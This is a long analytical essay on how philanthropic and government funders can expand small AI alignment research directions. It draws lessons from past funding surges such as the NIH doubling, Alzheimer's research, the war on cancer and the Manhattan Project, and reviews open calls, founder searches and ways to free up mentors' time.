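
The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a more elaborate process, in which an applicant can receive a grant because one evaluator strongly supports it, even if the others are indifferent. The fund recruits temporary grantmakers, called recommenders, who spend a month or two looking into the applicants. Each recommender estimates how much good the next dollar to each applicant would do, and software uses these estimates to simulate how each recommender would spend the money. The donors decide how much weight to give each recommender.

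A critic of Coefficient Giving who has been one of these recommenders argued that if temporary staff can make good grants after a month or two, the job is easy and Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too. If the job is hard, the critic said, the fund is doing harm and should stop. Muehlhauser answered that Coefficient Giving already supports many of the fund's grantees. He knew of information that made him doubt some of the other grants, and he wondered whether a grantmaker with more time would have decided differently. He also thought that nearly all of the fund's grants go to applicants, whereas most of his new staff would work on strategy and active grantmaking.

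Some applicants are easy to judge and others are hard. In a month, a recommender can learn that a well-known group does good work and needs money, but a month is short for deciding whether an unfamiliar theory of agency is promising. The fund therefore serves agent foundations well only when a recommender already knows the subject. Mowshowitz, who values such work, has advised the fund, but researchers can't count on someone like him advising it in every round.

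### Outside reviewers

Another reader suggested that funders use part-time external reviewers, as most research agencies do. This helps when there are more experts to draw on elsewhere, but a recent trial at three medical journals, which Boudreau also reviews, shows how hard it is to recruit reviewers when there aren't. The editors tried to add a librarian with expertise in literature searches to the reviewers of some manuscripts. Several manuscripts needed between 8 and 11 invitations before anyone accepted, and almost a fifth never got a librarian. Yet the specialists seem to have mattered, because the manuscripts for which editors sought a librarian were about 14 percentage points more likely to be rejected after the first review.

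A funder could instead ask a reviewer from a neighbouring field, such as a logician for agent foundations. If the medical school's results carry over, such a reviewer would be more generous than an insider and worse at spotting problems. The logician might also reward an elegant theorem that is irrelevant to alignment.

A grantmaker who takes expert advice still needs to understand the subject. In *More on Deferral*, Lawsen recalls decisions worth tens of millions of dollars on which two of the world's top five or so experts gave contradictory answers. He had to follow their arguments and push back until he could form a view. He also warns that an expert may answer a slightly different question from the one asked, and that the grantmaker has to notice.

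### Lotteries

If reviewers can't rank good proposals reliably, a funder could reject the clearly bad ones and draw lots among the rest. Supporters say this would save scientists thousands of hours writing applications and reduce the influence of insiders. Casadevall's results fit the idea well, since the scores separated the top fifth from the bottom half but barely distinguished between proposals within the top fifth.

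In a lottery, hard-to-judge directions would avoid the low scores that novel work receives, but only if their proposals pass the first stage, where somebody still has to decide which ones are clearly bad. A generalist who can't follow a proposal may reject it for that reason. A lottery also gives each direction money in proportion to the number of its proposals that pass. If 3 of the 100 passing proposals are from agent foundations researchers, they can expect 3% of the grants, however valuable their work is.

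A lottery also can't decide who should be funded again when the grants end, because someone with a good result would have the same chance in the next draw as someone with a bad one. To do better, the funder has to find someone who can tell the results apart.

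## What happened when other sciences received money quickly?

Most alignment grants are too recent to judge by their results. Older sciences have longer records, and the US government has several times greatly increased funding for one of them within a few years.

### Doubling the NIH budget

In 1998 a coalition in Congress wanted to double the NIH budget over ten years. The Clinton administration chose to do it in five, and annual spending rose from about $14 billion to $27 billion by 2003. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, studied the results because Congress was considering a similar increase for other sciences. They put the rise at 76% after inflation, or 66% when adjusted with a price index for biomedical research.

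They found little sign that research grew to match the funding. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories kept rising at a steady rate after 1999. Biology and medicine did not gain a larger share of American scientific papers, although they were getting a larger share of the country's basic research money. Another study, by Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren, compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 with those who narrowly missed one. The winners published only a little more, though the difference was larger for younger scientists.

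The extra money may still have achieved something, because paper counts ignore quality and nobody knows how many papers there would have been without the doubling. Other economists have traced NIH grants to new treatments, so the research is clearly valuable on average. Freeman and Van Reenen conclude only that NIH would have got more science from its money if it had raised spending more evenly.

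Their figures for the R01, the main NIH grant for a scientist who leads a laboratory, show what happened to applicants:

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 20,483 | 24,702 | 29,221 |
| Awards | 6,266 | 7,450 | 6,061 |
| Success rate, first-time applicants | 21.3% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Success rate, previously funded applicants | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |
| First-time winners who succeeded with their original proposal | 61% | 49% | 34% |

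During the doubling, awards rose by 19% and applications by 21%, so a scientist's chance of winning one hardly changed. Then the budget stopped growing while applications kept rising, and by 2007 the budget bought about 11% less research than at its peak. In 2006 NIH made fewer of these awards than in 1998, although its budget was roughly twice as large before adjusting for inflation. More scientists also had to revise and resubmit their applications, which could delay a project by a year.

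Most of the people hired with the new money were in junior positions. The number of postdocs (researchers with a doctorate who work in someone else's laboratory) rose quickly, while the number of scientists leading laboratories barely changed. The gap looks smaller on another measure, which shows senior life science faculty growing by 13% and biology postdocs by 18%. Much of the increase in postdocs came from people born abroad, about half of whom had also trained abroad. About three quarters of postdocs in the 1970s found academic jobs, but Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20% to 30% of the larger number in the 2000s to do so.

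Michael Teitelbaum, a demographer who studied scientific careers, described the cause in 2008 as a feedback loop. Research grants pay for students and postdocs, who do most of the work and later apply for grants of their own. More funding therefore creates more demand for funding a few years later. In *Double research funding?*, the economist Jaffe makes a similar argument and concludes that the surge hurt American life scientists, although he strongly supports spending more on science.

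The alignment employers in the MATS interviews could not find enough people ready to lead, whereas biomedicine had plenty of trained people who wanted to lead a group but too few posts and grants for them. In both fields, money can increase the number of trainees much faster than the number of people in charge of them.

### Why an end to growth can feel like a cut

Part of the slump happens because grants last several years. Suppose a funder has $100 million a year and makes four-year grants, so $25 million is free for new grants each year. If its budget grows by 15% a year for five years, roughly as the NIH budget did, it can start $66 million of new grants in the fifth year. If the budget then stays flat, existing commitments leave only $42 million for new grants in the sixth year, a 36% drop without any cut to the budget.

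Newcomers looking for permanent work face a similar drop. Freeman and Van Reenen borrow a formula that economists use for investment in machines:

K(t) = I(t) + (1 − δ) × K(t − 1)

Here K(t) is the number of working scientists in year t, I(t) is the number who enter that year, and δ is the share who leave. In a field of 1,000 scientists where 5% leave each year, 50 newcomers a year keep the field the same size. If the field grows by 100 people a year until it reaches 1,500, it takes in 170 newcomers in the fifth year. To stay at 1,500, it then needs only 75 a year. More than half of the openings disappear in one year, just as the people who trained during the boom start looking for work.

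Freeman and Van Reenen also assume that disruption rises faster than the rate of growth, so building five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as building one. If each year's disruption rises with the square of the number of people added that year, adding 500 people over 5 years causes four times as much total disruption as adding them over 20.

That argument doesn't account for a deadline. A funder who expects the important decisions about AI within five years can't spread growth over twenty, and may accept a good deal of waste to have more researchers now. Short timelines also weaken their recommendation to prefer the younger of two equally good applicants because that person has more years left to use what they learn from the project. But short timelines don't make the money easier to absorb. The NIH budget doubled in five years, while Coefficient Giving's yearly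 commitments to AI safety have risen about sixfold in two.

The boom did not permanently raise NIH's budget. The Finch and Pea's *All trace of the doubled NIH budget has vanished* (2013) reports that the budget was by then substantially below where it would have been if it had kept growing at its earlier rate of 3.3% a year after inflation. NIH probably still spent more in total over those fifteen years than it would have with steady growth. But a scientist who began training in 2001 had to find a job after the budget stopped growing.

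### How much of the money went into pay?

During the American defence build-up of the early 1980s, federal research spending rose by 11% as a share of the economy between 1980 and 1984. Goolsbee compared census data on research workers' pay with changes in this spending. According to Romer, he estimated that the build-up raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%. If spending on each group had also risen by 11%, about half of the increase would have gone into higher pay and the rest into more work. This split is only a rough guide, because the 11% covers all federal research.

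Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what government research spending achieves may be 30% to 50% too high, so a programme credited with 100 extra units of research may have produced between 67 and 77. He also noted that companies without government contracts have to pay their scientists more, so they do less research of their own. A large grant to one alignment group could have the same effect on other groups that compete for the same few people.

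These are effects over a few years, and a new physicist takes about a decade to train. Over a longer period, higher pay should attract more people, but Romer thinks American universities respond poorly. In the 1990s, 12% of white students entered university planning to study natural science, but only 8% graduated in it. For engineering, the figures were 9% and 5%. Science departments also graded harder. In one sample of selective universities, 54% of students in second-level mathematics courses got an A or a B, compared with 85% in English.

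Students also knew little about their prospects. Romer had an assistant start applications to 60 leading graduate departments in science and engineering and ask what their graduates earned. None of them provided salary figures, while seven of the ten leading business schools included them in the application packet.

Romer therefore wanted the government to subsidize the supply of scientists directly. He proposed paying universities $10,000 for each additional science or engineering degree, which would come to about $1 billion a year for 100,000 degrees. Another $1 billion a year would fund 50,000 graduate fellowships of $20,000 each, which students could take to any university. He suggested offering the fellowships to a random selection of promising school leavers, so the government could see whether the offer changed what they studied.

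Some of Romer's figures count against a simple version of this plan. In the life sciences, where federal research money had grown fastest, the share of people without a permanent full-time job in science or engineering five or six years after their doctorate rose from 11% in 1973 to 39% in 1995, before the NIH doubling began. More doctorates don't help if the shortage comes at a later stage, and Romer mainly wanted more scientists for private industry rather than academia. An alignment funder who followed his advice would first have to find out which stage is short of people. The MATS interviews suggest that the shortage comes after the fellowships, so paying for more fellowships would repeat the mistake made in the life sciences.

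Romer also mentions a success closer in size to a new research direction. In the 1960s the US government helped create computer science as an academic subject. The first American department opened at Purdue University in 1962, and the defence department's research agency gave a few universities large, flexible grants that lasted for years. The field's founders came mostly from mathematics and electrical engineering. Forty years later, Romer wrote that the payoff still seemed to be growing. A famous success like this is easier to remember than new subjects that governments funded without result.

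### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

Recruiting researchers from nearby subjects is quicker than training new ones, but they have to be willing to change subjects. NIH sometimes sets aside $2 million to $3 million for research on a narrow topic, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, used these competitions to measure how much scientists will change their work for money.

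*Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) first examines whether scientists who won NIH funding did anything they would not have done anyway. It compares scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic NIH had chosen, so they had not simply relabelled their old work. Both effects faded after four to five years.

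Myers then looked at who had entered each competition. According to the American Economic Association's summary, *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), scientists were far more likely to apply when the topic was close to their previous research, and the amount of money on offer mattered much less. Being among the 1% of scientists whose work was most similar to the topic had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

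Myers compared how far scientists would have had to move from their existing research with how much money they could win, and used this to estimate the price of a change in direction. Scientists would have to expect about $4 million to change their research by 30%, a common amount of change in his data. An earlier version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the cost of a qualitatively small change at an extra $1 million a year, a fourfold increase in funds.

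This $4 million is a research budget, and most of it pays for work on the new topic. The invented direction in the growth model spends a similar amount to train a mentor. There, five juniors have to spend three years each under supervision for one of them to become a mentor, which adds up to 15 junior-years. A mentor with three juniors costs $700,000 a year, so 15 junior-years cost $3.5 million. That money also pays for research, but an established scientist can start supervising much sooner than a junior can.

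The estimate may overstate what a funder would have to pay if it approached scientists directly. The published paper, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), describes the sum as expected funding, which depends on the chance of winning. Someone with a one-in-four chance would need a $16 million prize to expect $4 million, but a funder who makes a firm offer doesn't have to pay extra for that risk. In data on who applied, a scientist who never noticed the competition also looks the same as one who would have needed a very large sum.

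Getting researchers to change topic may cost even less in some subjects. A biomedical scientist who changes topic may have to replace equipment, staff and a stock of laboratory mice. A mathematician who moves into agent foundations has none of these to replace, but may have to move much further than 30% from their old work and may worry about how colleagues will see the change. According to one participant in the agent foundations discussion described earlier, money does not persuade such people unless they also find the problem interesting and solvable.

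In the published paper, Myers also estimated how productive the grants were. He found that competitions on chosen topics may attract more productive scientists, which could more than make up for the extra cost, and he did not conclude that funders should leave scientists to choose their own topics. He was surprised that no major funder he knew of paid scientists simply to change subject.

### The rise in Alzheimer's funding

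NIH came close to doing so in dementia research. In 2011 Congress passed a law requiring a national plan for Alzheimer's disease, and large budget increases followed. *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category in 2008* compares spending on 46 diseases. After inflation, funding for Alzheimer's and other dementias rose from $530 million in 2008 to about $2.4 billion in 2019, while the total for all 46 rose by only 10%. In a presentation to its advisers, NIH (2024) reported a sixfold increase between 2015 and 2023. Funding therefore grew by about 25% a year, faster and for longer than during the NIH doubling.

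Many of the scientists who received the money were new to the subject. Between 2015 and 2018, the National Institute on Aging, the part of NIH that handles most dementia research, gave R01 awards for this research to 695 scientists. About 38% of them, or roughly 264, had not worked on dementia before. Of these newcomers, 59%, or about 156, were established scientists who already had NIH funding in another subject and either moved into dementia research or added it to their existing work.

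One of the less established newcomers was a researcher named Baker, described in an article reposted by MADRC, a Massachusetts centre for Alzheimer's research. He studied senescent cells, which are old cells that have stopped dividing, and had once expected to rely on the National Cancer Institute for money. He entered Alzheimer's research by applying a method he already knew. He gave a drug that kills senescent cells to mice with an Alzheimer's-like illness, and they lost less of their memory. Those results helped him win his first independent NIH grant, from the National Institute on Aging, and he now leads a laboratory of six people.

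NIH also makes it easier for scientists to move into a new topic by adding money to their existing grants. In 2023 it gave 203 supplements, averaging about $350,000, for dementia research to scientists whose main grants were for something else. That average is far below Myers's $4 million, probably because a supplement requires a smaller change and the scientist keeps the original grant.

It is harder to say what the newcomers produced. NIH credits its investments with progress in diagnosing, treating and preventing dementia. But companies ran the large trials of the new Alzheimer's drugs, and much of the science behind those drugs is older than the funding rise. NIH also doesn't separate the newcomers' contributions from those of people already in the field. A fair test would compare the newcomers' dementia research with that of long-standing dementia researchers, and with what the newcomers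 would have done in their old subjects. The award figures allow neither comparison, so they show that money can bring experienced people into a subject quickly, but not that it speeds up cures.

Critics had also long complained that dementia researchers concentrated too much on one theory, in which clumps of a protein called amyloid cause Alzheimer's. If they were right, a newcomer with a different approach may be more valuable than another specialist, even if the newcomer makes beginner's mistakes.

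Funding has been less dependable recently. In early 2025 the Trump administration froze many federal grants, and funding stalled or expired at more than a third of the 35 American Alzheimer's research centres. It then began to resume, but for 49% fewer projects, according to Being Patient's *NIH Alzheimer’s Research Funding Is Back*. By April 2026 the campaign group Alzheimer's Impact Movement put annual funding at more than $3.9 billion. Newcomers who had rebuilt their laboratories around dementia had no other line of research to fall back on during the freeze, unlike those who had kept one.

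### The war on cancer

President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971. The National Cancer Institute's budget roughly tripled, from about $230 million in 1971 to about $690 million in 1975. Supporters often compared the effort to the moon landing, and some hoped for a cure by the country's bicentennial in 1976.

Some scientists objected to the comparison. Sol Spiegelman, a cancer researcher at Columbia University, said an all-out effort would be like trying to reach the moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. The engineers who planned the moon landing knew how rockets and orbits work, but in 1971 nobody knew how a normal cell becomes cancerous.

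Many researchers suspected that viruses caused cancer, and the institute had been spending heavily since 1964 to find human cancer viruses. Viruses turned out to cause only a minority of human cancers. In 1974 a committee led by the geneticist Norton Zinder criticised the virus programme because a small circle of scientists controlled its contracts with too little outside review. The programme had plenty of money, but it too had the problem of judging work in a small research direction.

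The search paid off in an unexpected way. In 1976 a team led by Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus showed that a cancer-causing gene in a chicken virus was a slightly altered copy of a gene found in healthy birds. Biologists went on to find many human genes that cause cancer when they are damaged. In 2001 American regulators approved imatinib, which blocks the protein made by one such gene. The drug turned a deadly leukaemia into a manageable disease for most patients. The methods virologists had developed also helped others identify HIV in the early 1980s.

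The war on cancer failed to meet its goal of curing cancer by 1976. The age-adjusted American death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke. The program did much better at funding basic biology, though this took decades to produce results. Spiegelman's objection was therefore right about the timetable and the choice of target, but it would have been a bad reason to spend nothing.

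Demski's view of alignment resembles Spiegelman's view of cancer, since Demski thinks confusion about basic concepts holds the work back. If he is right, money for agent foundations might produce useful mathematics, but a funder should not expect it to answer a particular question by a particular date. That is a problem for a donor who wants results before AI systems become much more capable.

### The Manhattan Project

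The American effort to build an atomic bomb grew faster than any of these programmes. Scientists discovered in December 1938 that a uranium nucleus can split, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945. By then the project had spent about $2 billion and, at its peak, had employed around 125,000 people.

The American atomic bomb project began slowly, although the expertise existed. *Industrializing a small field* recounts that British scientists worked out that a bomb would need a few kilograms of uranium, not tons as people had thought. The chairman of the American committee on uranium locked their report in his safe and did not show it to the other members. The physicist Mark Oliphant eventually flew to the United States and pressed the case in person. Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran much of the country's wartime research, then won President Roosevelt's backing. He recruited a handful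 of scientific leaders, including the presidents of Harvard and MIT, and they brought in the rest.

The post presents this as a model for AI safety. The safe is a good example of a limit in the funder's office, since for months the project lacked an official who would act on what scientists already knew. The later growth is harder to copy. Physicists had already studied the nucleus for decades and could measure whether a chain reaction was possible. Many of the staff at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, were in their twenties, but they worked beside some of the best physicists alive.

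Los Alamos also accounted for only about 4% of the Manhattan Project's $2 billion cost. Most of the money went into enormous plants for producing uranium and plutonium, which existing companies such as DuPont knew how to build and run. The total therefore mainly shows how much construction a country can buy once researchers know what they need, and it is a poor guide to how much money a research group can absorb.

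The war also made scientists willing to leave their own research, because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and much of American academic physics stopped. An alignment funder has no comparable power to move researchers, and if one direction took so many that work in neighbouring ones stopped, it might do more harm than good.

### How far do these cases resemble a small direction?

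None of these programmes is a close match for a direction with a few dozen researchers, but each has something in common with one.

| Case | Like a small alignment direction | Unlike it |
|---|---|---|
| NIH doubling | trainees can multiply faster than leaders | tens of thousands of scientists, many of them ready to lead |
| Defence build-up | the specialists it needed were scarce | it raised demand across whole professions |
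| Myers's competitions | a few million dollars for a narrow topic | costly laboratories and a familiar funder |
| Alzheimer's | the funder wanted outsiders to join | hundreds of groups already worked on the disease |
| War on cancer | basic concepts were missing | doctors could see whether patients lived longer |
| Manhattan Project | few people worked on the problem at first | a measurable goal and wartime authority |

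The NIH doubling is a better guide to funding AI safety as a whole than to funding one direction. When every part of biomedicine expanded at once, laboratories could find extra trained people only abroad or in other professions. Alzheimer's research expanded even faster, but it could recruit from cancer biology, ageing research and the rest of neuroscience. A small direction has even more outside researchers to draw on relative to its size. The invented direction has six mentors, so it could double that number by recruiting six willing people from the thousands who work in mathematics and theoretical computer science. If every alignment direction tried this in the same year, they would start bidding against each other for the same people.

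Expertise from a nearby field is less useful when newcomers can't see how to apply it. Baker could test a drug on mice that were already a standard model of Alzheimer's. In interpretability, a neuroscientist or physicist can often similarly try a familiar method on a published language model. A logician who wants to enter agent foundations has no such agreed test, and in this respect the field resembles cancer research in 1971 more than nuclear physics in 1942.

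Newcomers also need to believe that the money will last. Myers's grant winners drifted back to their previous research within about five years, and they lost little by doing so because their old fields were still there. A scientist who builds a group around a small alignment direction takes a larger risk, because there may be only one or two funders, and much of those funders' wealth depends on AI share prices. If they stop funding the direction after three years, the new mentors could leave before any of their juniors are ready to replace them.

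## Which kinds of spending raise the limit?

A funder can raise a direction's limit by paying for what the direction is short of, such as experienced people from other subjects, founders for new groups, or more free hours for its current mentors.

### Open calls

In an open call, a funder describes the work it wants and lets anyone apply. This is a good way to find people the funder has never heard of.

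The Alignment Project has published the fullest figures. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in thirteen of all applications. The average grant is £450,000. The winners work in only 8 countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

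The call was fast by the standards of public research funding. It opened on 30 July 2025, and AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) gave applicants six weeks to submit a first proposal. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to complete a full proposal with a research sponsor's help. AISI planned to decide in November, and the government announced the winners on 20 February 2026, almost seven months after the launch.

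The fund began with a little over £15 million, and new partners raised the total to £27 million. OpenAI gave about £5.6 million of this, and its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains that the money would pay for more of the projects the fund had already vetted. At the average grant size, the first £15 million would have covered about 33 projects, and the extra £12 million covered the other 27. The field could therefore use almost twice the original sum within months without training any new mentors, which is good evidence that money was a limit, at least at the bar AISI applied. Funding the other 41 shortlisted proposals would have cost about £18 million more, but AISI did not say how many of them it rejected for quality and how many for lack of money.

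Several of the winners were already leaders in other subjects. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT will apply mechanism design, the study of how rules and incentives shape behaviour, to the control of AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a way to train AI models that should give more predictable results. People like these don't need three years of supervision, but they may need someone to tell them which problems matter for alignment. AISI offered grantees an expert researcher to discuss ideas with.

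AISI named the winners but didn't break down applications by research area, so outsiders can't tell which areas drew few good proposals. *Industrializing a small field* offers one clue, since it proposed that funders recruit cryptographers to work on verification. The fund supports several cryptographers, but they mostly work on watermarks, backdoors and proofs that certain problems are hard, and only one of their grants is explicitly for verification. An open call can attract the right kind of expert without getting them to work on the problem the funder most wants solved.

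The government had promised a second round for summer 2026. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, though AISI still expected to offer other academic grants. AISI gave no reason. Several members of the team that ran the fund had left in June to start Resolution.

In its larger *Request for Proposals* (2025), Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) planned to spend about $40 million over five months, in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants first sent 300 words and could expect a reply within two weeks. The money could pay for anything from computing to a new professor's laboratory. A new laboratory costs more and takes longer to produce results than a single project, but it adds a mentor with a permanent job.

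The funder admitted that its 21 research areas were biased towards subjects its evaluators knew. Seven of them concerned model transparency, which includes interpretability. Only three of the 21 were marked as having a high bar: AI models with a more transparent design, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. Most agent foundations proposals would fall under the last two, so if the funder received few, its call for proposals may have discouraged applicants.

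A commenter on *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* thinks this problem goes beyond one call. In the commenter's view, most of Coefficient Giving's grantmakers don't understand the hardest parts of alignment in technical detail, so they rarely seek out the projects that people who do would choose. Grantmakers also have trouble learning from these people, because most of those who talk to grantmakers are asking for money. A funder could reduce this problem by paying a few specialists for advice, on the condition that they don't apply for grants that year.

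After the 2025 call closed in April, Coefficient Giving wrote in a job advertisement that with more technical grantmakers it might reopen the call, perhaps permanently, to match the "substantial interest" from researchers. So a shortage of people to read proposals was probably one reason it stayed closed. The advertisement doesn't show how many of those researchers were good enough to fund, and there seem to be no published totals for applications or awards by area.

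OpenAI ran an earlier call, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. It offered $10 million in total, with grants of $100,000 to $2 million and a one-year fellowship for graduate students worth $150,000, half of it for research costs and computing. Applicants needed no experience in alignment. Jan Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, reported that the programme funded 50 of about 2,700 applications. Roughly half of the funded projects were on weak-to-strong generalisation (whether a weaker supervisor can train a stronger AI system to do its best), the topic OpenAI had listed first. Newcomers often propose what the funder has just described, so the mix of projects in a call may reflect the call's wording as much as the supply of talent.

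The student fellowships relied on supervisors whom universities already employed. For example, the University of Oxford (2024) announced an OpenAI grant for doctoral student Constantin Venhoff's research under two Oxford supervisors. Students funded this way don't have to wait for mentors at alignment nonprofits, but one year of funding covers only part of a doctorate.

The best measure of an open call is how many winners are still doing alignment research after their grant ends. Ganguli is listed under interpretability among the recipients of an earlier call, for which Open Philanthropy recommended $15.7 million, so he has returned to alignment funding at least once. One case is weak evidence, but funders could easily check the rest of the list.

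### Recruiting founders

An open call does little for a project that nobody has thought of leading. In December 2025, Muehlhauser listed some of these projects in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*. They included software to prevent the theft of AI models, tools for spotting dangerous AI behaviour in everyday use, better incident reporting, and technology for checking whether countries are keeping to an AI treaty. He added that people were already working on some of them, but not at the scale he wanted.

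Few of these gaps are in alignment research. Someone who has built security software could lead work on the first even if they never had an alignment mentor, so a headhunter has thousands of candidates to approach, compared with perhaps a few dozen who could found an agent foundations group.

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving began a broader search called Project Tailwind. In Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind*, the funder calls top talent "the bottleneck to progress" and describes several ways of finding it. As well as taking applications, it is using talent scouts, paying a bounty for referrals and contacting people directly. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three sizes of grant:

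- $200,000 to $2 million for 9 to 18 months, to test an idea and build a team
- $2 million to $20 million for 18 to 36 months, to launch an organisation
- $20 million to $200 million or more, for an exceptional founding team or an organisation with a strong record

In the invented direction, a mentor and three juniors cost $700,000 a year. A $2 million grant over 18 months would pay for about two such groups, and a $20 million grant over three years for nine or ten. The direction has only six mentors, so the larger grant makes sense only if the founder can bring in experienced people from elsewhere.

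Giving money in stages limits the cost of picking the wrong founders. Suppose a funder backs ten people and three of their projects deserve to grow. Giving all ten $10 million costs $100 million. Giving each $1 million first, and then $10 million to the best three, costs $40 million. This saving depends on whether someone can identify those three after about a year. That is realistic for a security tool, and perhaps for an interpretability group, but a year may be too short to judge a new theory of agency.

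Tailwind also saves staff time by using software to filter out proposals that look irrelevant or written by AI, and Coefficient Giving doesn't promise to answer everyone. These practices keep the process quick but make it easier to miss a strange, good idea. Coefficient Giving suggests topics in *Build something important* and is open to others. It also advises some founders to start a team inside an existing organisation, which avoids paying twice for administration. This is its first call for founders, so there are no results to judge yet.

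### An institute for mathematicians

The Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which Jacob Tsimerman is founding with an initial $10 million from Coefficient Giving, recruits from one neighbouring subject, mathematics. It aims to bring 10 to 30 mathematicians to the San Francisco Bay Area by January 2027 and to have 30 to 100 in September. Even the lower September target is close to the size of Iliad's agent foundations conference, which had about 35 places.

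The institute's plan depends on having good problems. If new mathematicians needed as much supervision as the juniors in the growth model, 30 of them would need ten alignment mentors and 100 would need 33. Most will need far less, since an experienced mathematician knows how to do research. But the institute will still need a few alignment researchers to explain what a result would be used for, so that the mathematicians don't spend a year on an irrelevant theorem.

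The $10 million will not last long at the planned size. At $250,000 a person, 30 mathematicians cost $7.5 million a year and 100 cost $25 million, not counting computing or offices. Anyone who leaves a permanent university post to join will want to know who will pay them in the third year.

Tsimerman has an advantage over an ordinary funder because a Fields medallist can show other mathematicians that the work is respectable. Recent AI successes in mathematics may also make some of them more willing to leave their old problems. The hiring targets date from September 2026, so it is too early to know how many people will accept or how many will stay.

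### Programmes that start before their staff exist

Funders sometimes set money aside for a subject that hardly anyone works on and rely on it to attract people. An early example is the Cooperative AI Foundation, which started in 2021 with a $15 million philanthropic commitment to support research on how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people. It has since paid for research grants, doctoral fellowships and summer schools, and in 2025 it published a report with dozens of contributors on the risks of many AI systems interacting.

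Putting the money in an endowment reassures newcomers that the subject will still have a funder in a few years, but it keeps the yearly budget small. A $15 million endowment that pays out 4% a year indefinitely provides $600,000 a year, less than the cost of one mentor with three juniors. Spending the same $15 million evenly over ten years provides $1.5 million a year, enough for two such groups. An endowment suits a direction that has to train its people slowly, but not a funder with short AI timelines.

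The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) made a larger attempt with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop AI systems with mathematical guarantees that they will stay within stated limits. No existing group of specialists did exactly this, so ARIA assembled one from several fields. ARIA's *Funded projects* mentions experts in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, and in formal verification, which means proving that software meets a specification.

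One award went to engineers who study electricity networks. They wanted several AI controllers to learn together how to balance supply and demand, but network operators had not adopted the method because nobody could guarantee its safety. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), the team led by Thomas Morstyn will write precise safety specifications, build a graded series of test problems and develop shared software.

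This award gives ARIA an experienced leader, problems that newcomers can start on, and tools that other people can use, all of which are scarce. But Morstyn wants to make power systems safe, so his students may become excellent power engineers and never supervise anyone in alignment. A funder can find out whether such a programme has built a lasting research direction by counting how many of its people still work on AI safety five years after the grants end.

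### Giving existing mentors more time

The methods so far are ways to find new people. A funder can often get results sooner by freeing up the time of a direction's existing mentors, although this gets much less attention.

A research manager helps junior researchers run their projects without being the expert on the subject. They might meet each researcher every week, keep the plan realistic, help with the writing and warn the mentor when a project is stuck. MATS employs research managers, and Kidd has called for more of them so the programme can grow.

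In the earlier example, a mentor has 336 hours for supervision every six months and spends 112 of them on each junior. If a research manager handles 28 hours of each junior's meetings, the mentor spends 84 hours per junior and can supervise four people instead of three. Suppose one manager, who costs $120,000 a year, can do this for three mentors. That makes room for three more juniors, so the manager costs $40,000 a year per added junior, or $190,000 including the junior's salary.

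That is well below the $270,000 that full-time assistants cost per added junior. Two shared managers would raise the number of juniors who can be supervised from 18 to 24, and the funding the direction can use from $4.2 million to $5.34 million a year. The gain is limited because a manager who doesn't know the subject can't choose and define the problems.

These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real effect. MATS has enough mentors to measure it. It could give half of them a research manager, offer the others the same number of fellows but no manager, and ask independent readers to compare the projects.

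The easiest way to free up a university mentor's time may be to pay for relief from teaching. Suppose a professor teaches four courses a year, each taking 150 hours, and the university will release them from a course for $40,000. Release from two courses costs $80,000 and frees 300 hours. A junior takes 224 hours of the professor's time a year, so the professor gains room for about 1.3 more juniors, at a total cost of roughly $210,000 each. That is a little more than with a research manager, but the professor can spend the time on any part of the work, including choosing problems. The department has to agree and find a replacement, so the relief usually starts in the next academic year. Teaching less can also make recruiting harder, because professors find some of their best students by teaching them.

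Visiting posts bring an experienced outsider into an alignment group for a few months. At a mentor's salary of $250,000 a year, a six-month visit costs $125,000. If one visitor in four stays in the direction, each new mentor costs about $500,000; at one in ten, the cost is $1.25 million. By comparison, a direction in the growth model spends $3.5 million on supervised work for every mentor it trains. In both cases, the money also pays for the research that visitors or juniors do. A visit lets the outsider test the subject without giving up a job, and lets the group assess the outsider's judgement. Visitors take up mentors' time, so a group of three people should probably not host four at once.

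Funders can also pay experienced researchers to help researchers at other organizations. Good Ventures lists a $1.1 million grant to Redwood Research for working with outside researchers on projects related to Open Philanthropy's 2025 call. With this kind of grant, a professor who is new to alignment can get expert advice without either side changing employer.

Finally, a funder can promise the same money for longer. A mentor with a one-year grant can't safely take on a doctoral student, who needs support for three to five years. The mentor may also spend weeks of each year applying for the next grant, or accept a secure offer from an AI company. Such losses greatly slow a direction's growth, as the growth model showed. But long grants make it harder for a funder to leave a direction that disappoints. One compromise is to review the work every two years and guarantee a final year of money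 if the funder decides to stop, so that junior researchers can finish their work and look for jobs.

### Bounties

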